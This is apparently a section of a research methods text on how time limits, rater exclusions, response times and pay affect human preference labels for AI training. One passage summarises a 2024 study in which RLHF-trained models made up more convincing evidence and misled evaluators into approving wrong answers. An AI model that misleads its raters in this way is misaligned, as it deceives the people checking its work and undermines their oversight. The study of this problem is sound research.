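A time limit can stop raters from reading the answers or from weighing what they have read. The size of each effect depends on which part of the task the limit covers.

| Time condition | What it changes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The answers disappear at the limit, but the rater can still choose | Reading and rereading | The rater weighs the answers from memory |
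| Free reading, then a limit on the choice | Weighing | The rater decides while still reading |
| One limit on the whole item | Reading and weighing | The experimenter can't tell which mattered |
| The buttons stay locked for a minimum time | The shortest possible judgment | The rater waits without thinking |
| The answers stay up for a fixed time and the rater can't leave early | The shortest and longest viewing times | Extra time for fast raters hides the effect of a cap on slow ones |
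| Self-paced | Nothing | Pay or habit may already make raters hurry |

*Rethinking spontaneous giving*, a paper on economic games, shows why it matters when the clock starts. Earlier studies gave people 10 seconds on the screen where they made their choice but unlimited time on the instruction screen before it, so participants could work out what to do before the clock started. The paper's experiment put the instructions and the choice on one screen with a single time limit. It reported that extreme time pressure made people less cooperative, whereas some earlier studies had found the opposite. The shorter limit could have made people more selfish, or left some of them unsure of the rules.

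An experimenter can separate the effects of reading time and thinking time by varying both. Some raters see the answers briefly and others for longer, and within each group some must choose at once while others can take as long as they like. If only the viewing time affects their choices, the developer should give raters longer to read. If only the time for choosing affects them, raters have seen enough of the text but need longer to think about it.

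A self-paced group shows how people rate without a timer, but they may still rush if they are paid per label. To approximate considered judgment, an experimenter also needs a group that has to wait a minimum time before answering and has a reason to use that time to think.

The experimenter then has to check that each condition worked. Recorded times show whether raters in the capped group spent less time on each item, and whether those with a minimum wait clicked as soon as the buttons unlocked. The software can also record how far raters scrolled and whether they switched to another window. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) estimated how long people's eyes rested on each word of a prompt and its two answers. A similar set-up with a timer would show which parts of the text raters stopped reading when their time was limited.

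A cheaper check is to plant errors. The experimenter writes pairs in which one answer contains a factual mistake, in the opening sentence for some raters and in the last paragraph for others. If a tight time limit makes raters miss only the late mistakes, the limit probably kept them from finishing the answer. If they also miss more of the early ones, they may have read the mistakes without thinking about them. As with attention checks, the experimenter should not use the results to decide whose labels to keep.

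### Relevance judgments and dog breeds

Maddalena and colleagues reported that limiting raters' time unexpectedly improved their judgments. They compared the majority vote on each article with existing relevance labels, including a set that six master's students made on a four-level scale. The table shows agreement with the students' labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For the fixed displays, they used fewer raters at longer times, which kept the total viewing time per article at about 150 seconds.

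| Time condition | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Cap of 15 seconds | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Cap of 30 seconds | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Fixed 13.7 seconds, 11 raters | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Fixed 25 seconds, 6 raters | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Fixed 30 seconds, 5 raters | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Fixed 50 seconds, 3 raters | 0.48 | 0.49 |

The caps made almost no difference. Most of the improvement came with the fixed displays, which gave the best results at 25 to 30 seconds. But a fixed 30-second display also prevents raters from leaving early, and three quarters of the judgments in the untimed pilot had taken less than 28 seconds, so most raters probably had to look at the article for longer than they would have chosen to. The benefit may therefore have come from making fast raters take longer rather than from limiting slow ones. When every duration had three raters, agreement rose until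 about 30 seconds and then levelled off, which fits this explanation.

The exact best duration is less certain than the published summary suggests. Maddalena reports a significant advantage for the best durations (p < 0.01), but in the American data kappa was 0.60 at 21.5 seconds, 0.54 at 25 and 0.61 at 30. If the last experiment used the same 40 articles as the pilot, as its topics suggest, a kappa of 0.61 has a standard error of about 0.1. The timed and untimed groups also came from separate rounds of data collection, so the raters may have differed.

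Very short limits did seem to lower agreement. In another round, raters judged two articles with a 30-second limit, then two each at 15, 7 and 3 seconds, and agreement was lowest at 3 seconds in both countries. Everyone went through the limits in the same order, so the effect of the limit can't be separated from the effect of practice. Maddalena wanted raters to get used to shorter limits gradually, and the first two judgments in a session tended to be worse anyway. Randomly assigning each rater to one limit would have avoided the problem.

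Rahbariasl, in *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, gave people 15, 30 or 60 seconds per document and found no significant difference in quality. This agrees with the weak effect of Maddalena's caps and does not support an optimum near 30 seconds.

*Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (Lim, Larson and colleagues, 2025) tested much shorter limits on viewing images. The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to see photographs of dogs for 100, 1,000 or 2,500 milliseconds and pick the breed from a list of ten. Each person judged 250 photographs and had unlimited time to answer after the picture disappeared. Before the timed task, everyone had to identify 27 out of 30 dogs correctly with no time limit. This screening couldn't distort the comparison between the groups, because nobody had yet experienced a limit.

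Accuracy was 88.3% at 100 milliseconds, 97.8% at 1,000 and 96.0% at 2,500, with two similar breeds counted as one. With only ten people per group, the slight fall at 2,500 milliseconds could be chance, although some people in that group complained that they wanted to move on sooner. The study had no untimed group, so Lim and colleagues compared their results with an older dataset in which people had classified different, blurrier pictures into broader categories such as frogs and trucks. They found no significant difference from the 1,000-millisecond group, but so many other things differed that the comparison is weak evidence of how the time limit affected accuracy.

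Filtering for agreement between raters removed many of the errors caused by short viewing times. When Lim and colleagues sampled three people from the 100-millisecond group and kept only photographs on which a large majority chose the same breed, the remaining labels were 99.6% correct. But only 161 of the 250 photographs remained, compared with 212 at 1,000 milliseconds. The discarded photographs probably included many of the hard ones, since accuracy at 100 milliseconds fell to 68.8% where the dog was small in the frame.

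Requiring raters to agree may not work for preference labels. Three people guessing at random among ten breeds seldom make the same mistake, so their agreement is a good sign that they are right. But when there are only two answers, three hurried raters can easily agree on the longer one. *compar:IA* raises the possibility that some voters don't read both answers carefully and rely on length, tone or formatting, although it doesn't test this. If they do, a strict agreement rule would make the dataset look cleaner while keeping the bias.

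Maddalena and Lim both scored labels against reference answers. Their results show that people can sometimes judge relevance or recognise a dog quickly, but they don't show that raters' preferences stay the same when they hurry. A rater may need only a few keywords to tell that an article is about carbon monoxide poisoning, but which of two pieces of advice they prefer may depend on a caveat near the end. Even for relevance, Maddalena found lower agreement on the two most technical topics and suggested that time limits might suit general topics better. An experiment on preferences would have to compare hurried labels with the same group's considered judgment, or with another benchmark the developer has chosen.

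### Wrong answers approved under a time limit

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied a situation closer to preference labelling. They trained small language models with RLHF and asked people to judge answers the models gave before and after training. For the reading task, 35 people saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which was correct. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Both tasks had known answers, and participants earned more for correct judgments.

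| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF | All judgments wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments on similar questions | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% and 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% and 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% and 45.7% |

The models had barely improved at the tasks, but people approved their answers more often. In the first row, the error rate after RLHF was higher than the 50% expected from guessing. With 250 questions, the gap is a little under three standard errors. If the gap is real, the arguments must have moved people towards the wrong choice. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model made up more convincing evidence and kept its arguments more consistent.

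Wen and colleagues did not vary how long raters had. People had three minutes for the reading task and ten for the programs, both before and after RLHF, so the time limit can't by itself explain the increase. The limit was short for the reading task, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,750 words, which would take more than 15 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. People also did not put in less effort on the trained models. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both cases, and they spent slightly longer on the programs after RLHF (558 seconds on average, compared with 540).

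The time limit may still have made people easier to mislead. An experimenter could test this by randomly giving evaluators either three or 20 minutes and having both groups judge answers from before and after RLHF. Suppose approval of wrong answers rises from 41% to 65% with three minutes, but only from 30% to 40% with 20. The 14-point difference between those rises would be the part attributable to the time limit. Detecting it would take roughly 370 judgments of wrong answers for each of the four combinations of time limit and model version, before adjusting for several judgments by the same person.

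The training setup is another reason not to blame time limits alone. The reward in the first row came from a model trained on judgments that people made without a time limit, yet RLHF against that reward still produced arguments that misled evaluators. More time for raters might have reduced the problem.

The language models had about seven billion parameters, which was already small in 2024. The study is therefore better evidence of how RLHF can exploit weak judgments than of how often current chatbots mislead their raters.

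### Raters who miss the deadline

Dropping raters who exceed the time limit can create an effect where none exists. Suppose half of all raters are fast and pick the longer answer 70% of the time, and half are slow and pick it 50% of the time. Suppose also that the limit changes nobody's choice, so raters overall pick the longer answer 60% of the time with or without it. If all the slow raters miss the deadline and the experimenter drops them, the figure for the timed group rises to 70%. The analysis then shows a 10-point effect that comes entirely from the exclusions.

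This problem was central to a long dispute in experimental economics. Rand, Greene and Nowak argued in 2012 that people are cooperative by intuition and become more selfish when they reflect. In one of their experiments, students in groups of four decided how much of their money to put into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Some had to decide within 10 seconds and others had to wait at least 10 seconds. Among those who followed the time rules, the hurried students contributed 15.31 percentage points more of their money. When the analysis included everyone, the difference was 8.6 points and not statistically significant.

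In *Intuition and cooperation reconsidered* (2013), Tinghög, Andersson and Bonn reported five further experiments, with about 2,500 people in three countries, on whether time pressure makes people cooperate more. None confirmed the effect. The researchers thought Rand and his co-authors had originally found it because they excluded the roughly 50% of people who answered too late. Rand and his co-authors replied that the difference was significant with everyone included when they combined two of their own experiments.

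Twenty-one laboratories repeated the student experiment with 3,596 people, following a plan they had published in advance, on which Rand had advised. *Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) found a difference of 10.37 points among those who kept to the time rules. With everyone included, the difference was −0.37 points. Despite a countdown on the screen, 65.9% of those with the 10-second deadline missed it, while 7.5% of the other group failed to wait.

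A rough calculation from those figures, assuming the few who failed to wait made little difference, suggests that the third who met the deadline contributed about 10 points more than the waiting group, and the two thirds who missed it about 6 points less. Across everyone given the deadline, these differences roughly cancel out. In earlier studies, faster people tended to be more generous even without a deadline, so dropping the slow ones would leave a more generous group even if the deadline had no effect. Bouwmeester and colleagues conclude that the results are consistent with selection and no effect of time pressure.

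This did not settle the question about cooperation, because so many people missed the deadline that the experiment was a weak test of real haste. *Is intuition really cooperative?* tried to get more people to meet the deadline and reported more cooperation under time pressure, which it called the first independent evidence for the effect. None of the 12 earlier time-pressure studies by researchers outside Rand's group had found it. The lesson for rater experiments is more secure, because one decision about exclusions moved the estimate by more than 10 points.

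As with failed attention checks, it is safer to analyse raters by the condition they were assigned to, which statisticians call intention-to-treat analysis. Everyone assigned to the one-minute limit counts in that group, including those who took 70 seconds. This preserves the random assignment and shows what a developer would usually want to know, which is how imposing a one-minute limit affects the labels when some raters overrun.

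Overruns can make the estimate understate what the limit would do if everyone obeyed it. Suppose 40% of raters finish in time only because of the limit, and their share of choices for the longer answer rises by 10 percentage points. If nobody else changes, the average effect across all raters is 4 points. Dividing 4 by 0.4 recovers the 10, but only if the limit had no effect on the raters who missed it. That is doubtful for preference labels, because a one-minute limit could make a rater who would have taken two minutes hurry and finish in 70 seconds.

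It is better to prevent overruns through the study's design. Maddalena and Lim both removed the material at the time limit and let people answer afterwards. No rater sees it for longer than the limit, and researchers don't have to discard slow raters' labels.

Some labelling software instead closes the item when time runs out, which leaves no label to analyse. The experimenter can then report the range of possible results. Suppose 80 of 100 raters finish in time and 48 of them, or 60%, pick the longer answer. The share for all 100 would be 48% if the other 20 had all picked the shorter answer and 68% if they had all picked the longer one. An untimed group at 55% falls inside that range, so the data wouldn't show whether the limit raised or lowered the share. Sending the expired items to other raters would fill the gaps but add more labels from fast raters, which is the same selection problem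 as dropping the slow ones.

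## Using response times when conditions cannot be changed

A developer can't always run an experiment on working conditions. A contractor may control the pay and deadlines, or the raters may have finished the work years ago. If the labelling software recorded how long each judgment took, those times may help show whether a narrow majority reflects weak preferences or hurried raters.

A rater who picks answer A after five seconds may strongly prefer it, may have found the two answers easy to compare, or may have clicked without reading them. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) repeats an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky, in which people choose quickly between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus one dollar because the comparison is simple, not because they care much about the dollar. A rater could choose just as quickly between two answers that differ only by a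 typo.

### Separating strength of preference from caution

The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists developed in the 1970s, describes a choice between two options as a gradual build-up of evidence. The running total starts at zero and moves towards answer A at an average rate *v*, while random noise pushes it up and down. The rater picks A if the total reaches +*a* first, and B if it reaches −*a* first.

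The rate *v* represents the strength of the preference and is negative if the rater prefers B. The boundary *a* represents caution, since a rater with a higher boundary gathers more evidence before choosing. A deadline or low pay per item would probably lower *a*.

If the noise adds a variance of 1 per unit of time, the model leads to two short formulas, which Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, apply to preference labels:

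P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which runs from −1 to 1. When *v* is zero, the mean time is a². The first formula is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score gap of 2av, so a reward model trained only on choices can't distinguish a weak preference from a lack of caution.

If *v* is 1 and pressure halves *a* from 0.5 to 0.25, the preferred answer's share falls from 73% to 62%, as in the earlier Bradley-Terry example, although the preference hasn't changed. The table codes a choice of the preferred answer as 1 and a choice of the other as −1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the preferred answer's share to the other answer's share.

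| | Without pressure | Under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Caution, *a* | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Share picking the preferred answer | 73% | 62% |
| Log-odds | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Mean choice | 0.462 | 0.245 |
| Mean decision time | 0.231 | 0.061 |
| Mean choice divided by mean time | 2 | 4 |
| Recovered *v* | 1 | 1 |

To recover *v*, the developer multiplies the log-odds by the ratio of mean choice to mean time, halves the result and takes the square root:

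v = √(½ × log-odds × mean choice / mean time)

This gives √(½ × 1 × 2) = 1 without pressure and √(½ × 0.5 × 4) = 1 with pressure. The square root gives only the size of *v*, and the mean choice gives its sign. The unit of time is arbitrary. If one unit is 100 seconds, the mean decision time in the example falls from 23 seconds to 6.

If *v* is the same in both conditions, the pressure only made raters less cautious. When caution drops equally across items, score gaps shrink in the same proportion and no majority reverses, so the developer can treat the change like dilution and collect more labels. If *v* changed too, the pressure altered what raters weighed, perhaps because they stopped reading before a caveat near the end.

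Both conclusions depend on the model being correct. Suppose the pressure leaves *a* at 0.5 but makes raters click instantly and at random on half of the items. The preferred answer's share again falls to 62%, but the recovered *v* is 0.69. The developer would wrongly conclude that raters had weighed the answers differently, when they had clicked on half of the items without weighing the answers at all.

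Response times offer a partial check on the recovered *v*. If everyone judging a pair has the same *v* and *a*, the model predicts that raters who pick A and raters who pick B take the same time on average. In the random-click example, raters who pick the preferred answer average 13.7 seconds and the others average 8.1, because quick random clicks make up a larger share of the minority's choices. A gap like this suggests that the recovered *v* may be unreliable.

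The estimates also require a lot of data. If pressure halves *a* and lowers *v* from 1 to 0.7, developers need roughly 1,800 independent labels on the same pair in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in *v*. They rarely have that many, so they would have to combine many pairs, usually by fitting a reward model to the choices and response times together. And if they compare labels from before and after a contractor introduced a deadline, the raters or the items may have changed as well.

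### Proofs, simulations and human choices

Sawarni and colleagues treat the boundary as known and set it to 1, so the strength of preference is the mean choice divided by the mean time. They show that times are most useful when preferences are strong. With a boundary of 1, preference strengths of 3 and 4 lead raters to choose the preferred answer in 99.75% and 99.97% of comparisons. Telling those shares apart would take thousands of labels, but the mean times are 0.33 and 0.25. For reward models that add up weighted features of an answer, they prove that the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that it grows far more slowly when times are used as well.

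The experiments use only simulated response times. Even those on Pick-a-Pic, a real collection of prompts and generated images, use choices and times simulated from the scores of an existing model. The experiments therefore show that the method works when raters behave as the drift-diffusion model predicts, but not whether real raters behave that way.

Treating the boundary as fixed is also risky when working conditions differ. In the worked example, the ratio of mean choice to mean time doubles under pressure, from 2 to 4. A developer who assumed the boundary had stayed the same would conclude that the hurried raters had preferences twice as strong.

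The square-root formula can also give the wrong average *v* when it is applied to a group of raters who disagree. Suppose 70% of raters mildly prefer A (v = 0.5) and 30% strongly prefer B (v = −2), all with a boundary of 1. A wins 52% of the choices, but the average *v* is −0.25, which favours B. The formula gives about +0.04 for the whole group.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that choices and response times together can recover raters' average preference, even if each rater is anonymous and provides only one label. Their method gives faster choices more weight. It can estimate the boundary from the data but assumes that all raters share it, though Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between raters or over time. The method would also treat fast, careless clicks as strong preferences.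 If careless raters tend to click on the longer answer, it would exaggerate that tendency.

After simulations, the method was tested on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. The benchmark was the average of preferences fitted separately to each person's choices. On a measure where 1 means that an estimate points in exactly the same direction as the benchmark, the method reached about 0.998, and a standard model using only choices levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement is small, and since the benchmark itself came from choices, the test can't show that response times revealed anything about people's considered judgments.

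Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, studied how well a model can predict a new rater's choices from a few examples, without retraining. They prove that a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind language models, can keep mispredicting some new raters no matter how many of their choices it is given. Adding response times removes this error in their setting, provided the times are averaged over many people with the same preferences.

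In simulations with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using response times raised accuracy on unfamiliar types of rater from 69.4% to 87.5%, but lowered accuracy on familiar types from 92.5% to 90.5%. Sun and colleagues then used real choices that 42 people made between pairs of foods. With 16 examples from each new group of people, response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%. This is better evidence that response times carry useful information than a simulation is, but the participants only had to look at the foods, not read and compare two long answers.

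### Preferences distorted by framing

Benkert and colleagues assume that people answer faster the further they are from indifference, which is a weaker assumption than the full drift-diffusion model. They build on a 2023 study by Liu and Netzer, who found that people who answered an online survey question faster also tended to approve more strongly of the answer they chose. Their paper includes a method for estimating what people would choose without the influence of a frame, such as a default option or the order in which options appear.

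Suppose raters tend to favour whichever answer comes second, so that 70% pick A when A is second but only 50% pick it when B is second. The share who truly prefer A should lie between 50% and 70%. Raters who truly prefer the second answer pick it quickly, while those swayed by the order pick it more slowly. The method is to find a cut-off time at which the share who have picked A when A is second and the share who have picked B when B is second add up to 100%. If those shares are 58% and 42% at 30 seconds, the estimate is that 58% truly prefer A.

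This assumes that both arrangements sway an indifferent rater equally. It also assumes that a preference of a given strength produces the same response time whichever answer the order favours.

Benkert and colleagues tested the method on an experiment in which about 600 people said whether they would get a COVID-19 vaccine. When the default was vaccination, 30.3% declined, and when the default was to have no appointment, 34.2% declined. The method used the choices and response times in these two groups to predict that 33.8% would decline if there were no default. Averaging the two rates gives 32.3%. In a third group, which had no default, 33.5% declined.

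The match is impressive but may be partly due to luck. With about 200 people per group, each share has a standard error of about 3 points, nearly as large as the gap between the two defaults. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the two groups, the time-based estimate was the closest of three methods in 56.7% of the samples.

For preference labels, the method would suit effects of order and layout. It is a poor fit for deadlines and pay, because they don't come in two versions that push raters equally towards opposite answers. A deadline also changes the response times the method depends on.

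### Reading time, absences and differences in speed

The drift-diffusion formulas apply only to the time spent deciding, but labelling software usually records reading time too. Sawarni and colleagues note that this extra time may depend on the text. By the earlier estimate, a short prompt and two 200-word answers take about 113 seconds to read, compared with 23 or 6 seconds of deciding in the worked example. If the developer doesn't subtract the reading time, the recovered *v* is 0.41 without pressure and 0.23 under it, so the preference seems to have weakened by almost half even though it hasn't changed.

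Even a small error distorts the recovered values. Subtracting five seconds too little gives 0.91 and 0.74 instead of 1 and 1. Sawarni and colleagues prove that their own training method is much less sensitive to such errors, but that doesn't help a developer who also needs to estimate *a*.

PreferRead, the dataset introduced in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, gives some idea of how much of the response time is spent reading. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers. They had to move the mouse over blurred text to read it, and the software recorded how long the mouse rested on each word. Raters who disagreed with each other spent an average of 338 milliseconds per word on the answers, compared with 315 for raters who agreed. This fits the idea that close choices take longer, but the two answers together averaged about 272 words, so the difference is only about 6 seconds on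 top of roughly 86.

Subtracting a reading time also assumes that raters finish reading before they start to decide. In PreferRead, raters skipped more words towards the end of an answer, especially the one they rejected, which suggests that they often decided partway through. In 54% of trials they went back to a section they had already left. Rereading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, while going back and forth between the two answers was more common among those who disagreed. A long response time can therefore reflect either careful checking or indecision, and the total time isn't enough to tell which.

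Mouse tracking can at least help to identify careless clicks. A quick choice is more likely to reflect a strong preference if the rater uncovered most of both answers than if they uncovered only the opening lines. But the share of words uncovered is not a reliable measure of quality. Raters who agreed had uncovered 58% of the words and those who disagreed 57%, and a rater may reasonably stop reading an answer that is clearly bad. Blurring the text also changes the working conditions, and several participants in a pilot complained that it slowed them down.

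Raters who leave the screen create a different error. In the worked example, a single ten-minute break among 100 judgments would raise the mean time from 23 to 29 seconds and lower the recovered *v* from 1 to 0.89. The PreferRead researchers ignored any stay of more than four seconds on one word and dropped the 1.9% of trials in which the rater read less than a tenth of the text. Without word-level data, a developer could cap the time for the whole judgment, but a cap might also cut deliberation on hard items.

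Differences in speed between raters are easier to handle. In a survey on happiness, Benkert and colleagues divided each person's response time by the time the same person took to state their marital status. This cancels out general differences in speed. It doesn't help if one group finds the main question more confusing but both groups answer the baseline question equally quickly. For preference labels, the baseline could be a pair of similar length in which one answer is plainly better.

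*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of each rater's response times. Suppose one rater takes 40, 60 and 90 seconds over three pairs and another takes 10, 15 and 30. A method that compared raw times would treat all of the second rater's preferences as stronger than any of the first rater's. ResponseRank ranks each rater's judgments separately by speed and trains the reward model to give each rater's fastest choice the widest score gap. In simulations where raters differed widely in speed, it performed as well as a standard reward model while using 61% to 83% as much data.

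The method did not work as well with real response times. Standard preference datasets for language models don't record them, as Echenique and colleagues point out, but the MultiPref dataset does. In it, 227 crowdworkers compared AI answers, with four labels per pair. Kaufmann and colleagues ranked each rater's times among texts of similar length and found the times were not a useful signal of preference strength. When they instead ranked pairs by how much the four raters agreed, accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, was 3 percentage points higher than with a standard reward model. The ranking method can therefore work on real labels, and the problem was probably the response times.

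Kaufmann and colleagues suspect the task was too complicated. MultiPref raters also had to state how strong their preference was, judge the answers on several separate qualities and justify their choices, so the recorded times covered much more than the choice. Simpler tasks might produce more useful times, but the researchers did not test any.

Ranking response times also discards the information needed to separate strength of preference from caution. If a deadline halves all of a rater's times, their order stays the same, and ResponseRank can't detect the change. A developer who wants to use times to look for workflow effects should therefore keep the original times and record the moment of choice separately from any questions that follow it.

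## Varying pay without confusing effort with who takes the job

Suppose one labelling project pays $8 an hour and another pays $20. Both use the same items and instructions, but raters pick the longer answer 66% of the time in the first project and 58% in the second. The better-paid raters may have read further and relied less on length. But the projects may also have attracted different people. If some raters pick the longer answer 70% of the time and others 50%, whatever they earn, and the first group makes up 80% of the low-paid project and 40% of the high-paid one, the results would still be 66% and 58%, although pay hasn't changed anyone's choices.

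A pay scheme can change how a given rater works (the effort effect) and which people take the job (the selection effect). Only the effort effect is a workflow effect, because selection changes who the raters are. If the 8-point gap comes from effort, giving the current raters a raise would change their labels. If it comes from selection, a raise would change nothing until new people joined, and the developer would have to decide whose taste in answers it wants.

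Selection can have a large effect. *Productivity in Piece-Rate Labor Markets* (Guiteras and Jack, 2017) describes an American windscreen company that switched from wages to piece rates, which pay a fixed sum per unit of work. Productivity rose, but the economist Edward Lazear concluded that about half of the gain came from changes in who worked there.

### Herbst's two-stage experiment

Herbst (2025), in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, separated the two effects in a field experiment on data entry. He recruited 3,030 workers on Prolific to type out handwritten text for five minutes. The advertisement promised $1.00 for taking the job plus $0.03 per entry, and workers learned that it was an experiment only after they had finished. The design had four steps:

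1. Herbst randomly assigned each worker to one of 18 groups. The control group could work only for the piece rate. Workers in the other groups could choose between the piece rate and a fixed payment, which ranged from the equivalent of $1.20 an hour in one group to $21 in another.
2. Workers chose their contract. Of those offered $3 an hour or less, 21% took the fixed payment, compared with 74% of those offered more than $10.
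3. Just before the task began, Herbst gave a random subset of the workers who had accepted lower offers a surprise raise to $21 an hour.
4. He measured everyone's output, including that of workers who had turned the fixed payment down, and valued it at $0.03 per sentence.

To find the effort effect, Herbst compared whole groups, whatever their members had chosen. Because he had formed the groups at random, a difference in average output should come from the workers who took hourly pay. Dividing by the share who took it gives the effect on those workers:

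effort effect = (average of offer group − average of control group) / share who accept

Control workers produced $8.12 of typing an hour, and workers offered at least $10.80 produced $7.77. Dividing the $0.35 difference by the 74% who accepted gives an effect of about −$0.47. Herbst's own estimate, which uses all the groups, is that hourly pay cut output by $0.51 an hour, or 6.4% of the mean, with a standard error of $0.21. Adjusting for workers' experience, employment and demographics reduced the estimate to $0.37, only about two standard errors from zero, so the size of the effect is fairly uncertain.

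He measured the selection effect by comparing people who had received different offers but ended up on the same pay terms. Workers who turned down $3 an hour or less produced $8.53 at the piece rate, and those who turned down $10.80 or more produced $8.86. Both groups produced more than the control group's $8.12, as one would expect if fast typists knew they could earn more when paid by the sentence.

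The surprise raises allowed the same comparison among hourly workers, all earning $21 an hour. Those who had accepted an offer of $3 or less produced $5.65, those who had accepted between $3.60 and $9.60 produced $6.93, and those who had accepted $10.80 or more produced $7.47. Overall, Herbst estimates that a 10% higher offer drew in people who would have refused the lower offer and whose productivity was higher by 1.6% of the mean.

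He also used the raises to test whether the level of hourly pay mattered. Workers who had accepted the same offer produced about the same amount with and without the raise. The 6.4% fall is therefore an effect of paying by the hour instead of by the sentence, and is little evidence about the effect of paying more or less.

Without the random offers, the effort effect would have looked about three times as large. Among workers offered at least $10.80, the published averages imply that those on hourly pay produced about $7.39 and those on the piece rate $8.86. Of that $1.47 gap, $0.47 comes from effort and $1.00 from selection.

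The method assumes that an offer affects output only through the contract a worker chooses. That would be wrong if, for example, someone who had just turned down $15 an hour typed harder to avoid regretting it. Herbst checked whether piece-rate workers eased off once they had earned as much as the offer they had declined. He found no sign that they did, though he calls this a partial test. Everyone in the sample had answered an advertisement for piece work, so the experiment can't show what happens when hourly pay attracts people who avoid piece work altogether.

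### The same design with preference labels

A developer could advertise a labelling job at $0.50 per comparison. When raters arrive, the software offers some of them only that rate, others $12 an hour instead, and the rest $20 an hour. Of the raters who accept $12, a random half get a raise to $20 before they see any answers. Everyone judges the same pairs, and the developer measures the share of labels that go to the longer answer. The figures below are invented.

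| Hourly offer | Final pay | Share of group | Picked the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.50 per comparison | 100% | 62% |
| $12 | $0.50 per comparison | 60% | 58% |
| $12 | $12 an hour | 20% | 58% |
| $12 | $20 an hour, after a raise | 20% | 58% |
| $20 | $0.50 per comparison | 20% | 54% |
| $20 | $20 an hour | 80% | 54% |

Raters in the group offered $20 pick the longer answer 54% of the time on average, compared with 62% in the control group. Dividing this 8-point fall by the 80% who accepted the offer gives an effort effect of −10 points. The group offered $12 gives the same estimate, with a 4-point fall and 40% accepting. Comparing hourly with per-comparison raters within each offer would wrongly suggest that the contract makes no difference, because both pick the longer answer equally often.

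Selection hid this effect. Among raters all paid $0.50 per comparison, the share choosing the longer answer falls from 62% to 58% to 54% as the hourly offer they declined rises, so the raters who accept an hourly wage most readily must be those who like longer answers. They could be slow, thorough readers who enjoy detail and earn little when paid per comparison. Among raters paid $20 an hour, those who had accepted an offer of $12 pick the longer answer 58% of the time, while those offered $20 average 54%. The second group includes people who would also have accepted $12, so those who accepted only because the offer was higher must pick the longer answer 50% of the time.

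Selection brought in faster or slower workers in the typing task, but in preference labeling it can bring in people whose tastes differ without being mistaken. If the developer wants the views of a community, it should check how carefully the raters work and also compare the raters each offer attracts with that community.

A low acceptance rate makes the effort effect expensive to estimate. By the earlier formula, detecting the 8-point difference between the control group and the $20 group takes about 593 independent labels per group, equivalent to 58 raters giving 20 labels each. Detecting the 4-point difference at $12 takes 229 raters per group. Raters are probably more consistent across items in their taste for long answers than in their tendency to change labels, so the number of raters needed may be higher.

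Each rater should also judge the same number of pairs. If raters can stop when they like, pay per comparison lets fast raters supply more of the data. Suppose a fast rater labels 30 pairs in an hour and picks the longer answer 70% of the time, while a slow one labels 12 and picks it 50% of the time. Averaging the two raters' percentages gives 60%, but pooling their labels gives 64%.

Guiteras and Jack used a different method, which suits questions about the level of pay. They asked day labourers in rural Malawi for the lowest piece rate they would accept to sort beans. They then drew a random rate for each worker and hired the worker at that rate if it was at least the stated minimum. Workers did best by answering truthfully, because their answer affected only whether they got the job, not the rate. Researchers can measure the effect of pay on effort by comparing workers who had the same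 minimum but drew different rates, and measure selection by comparing workers who drew the same rate but had different minimums.

Higher rates increased the number of beans sorted, entirely because people worked harder. Men who had held out for higher rates were slightly less productive, the reverse of Herbst's result, and women showed no clear pattern. Guiteras and Jack suggest that men's other work rewarded skills that bean sorting doesn't need. Raters' other options for work vary too, so a developer can't assume that higher pay will attract more careful people.

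Experimenters who want to measure only how pay affects effort can use a simpler design. They advertise one job on one set of terms, then randomise pay after people have accepted, with nobody paid less than advertised. They should record anyone who leaves after learning their assigned pay, because departures can reintroduce selection.

### When bonuses improve accuracy

Three experiments randomised bonuses in this way, and their results differ. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues asked 1,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to find 20 spelling errors planted in an article. Everyone earned $0.50. Some were offered another $1 if they found 75% of the errors that other workers found, and they caught 1.3 more errors on average than workers offered no bonus. In a second round with 451 people, a five-cent bonus had little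 effect, but each extra dollar was associated with about 1.4 more errors found.

Workers also found 1.3 more errors when everyone got the extra dollar unconditionally, but this cost $1.50 per worker instead of $0.97. Ho and colleagues suspect that workers tried harder because they feared rejection: clients on the platform can refuse to pay for poor work, and a larger payment gives workers more to lose. When the researchers guaranteed the basic payment to anyone who found at least one error, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer errors. Flat pay can therefore include a hidden incentive to avoid rejection. Fear of rejection, like an agreement check, could lead raters to guess what the client wants, so every group in a pay experiment should have the same rejection rules.

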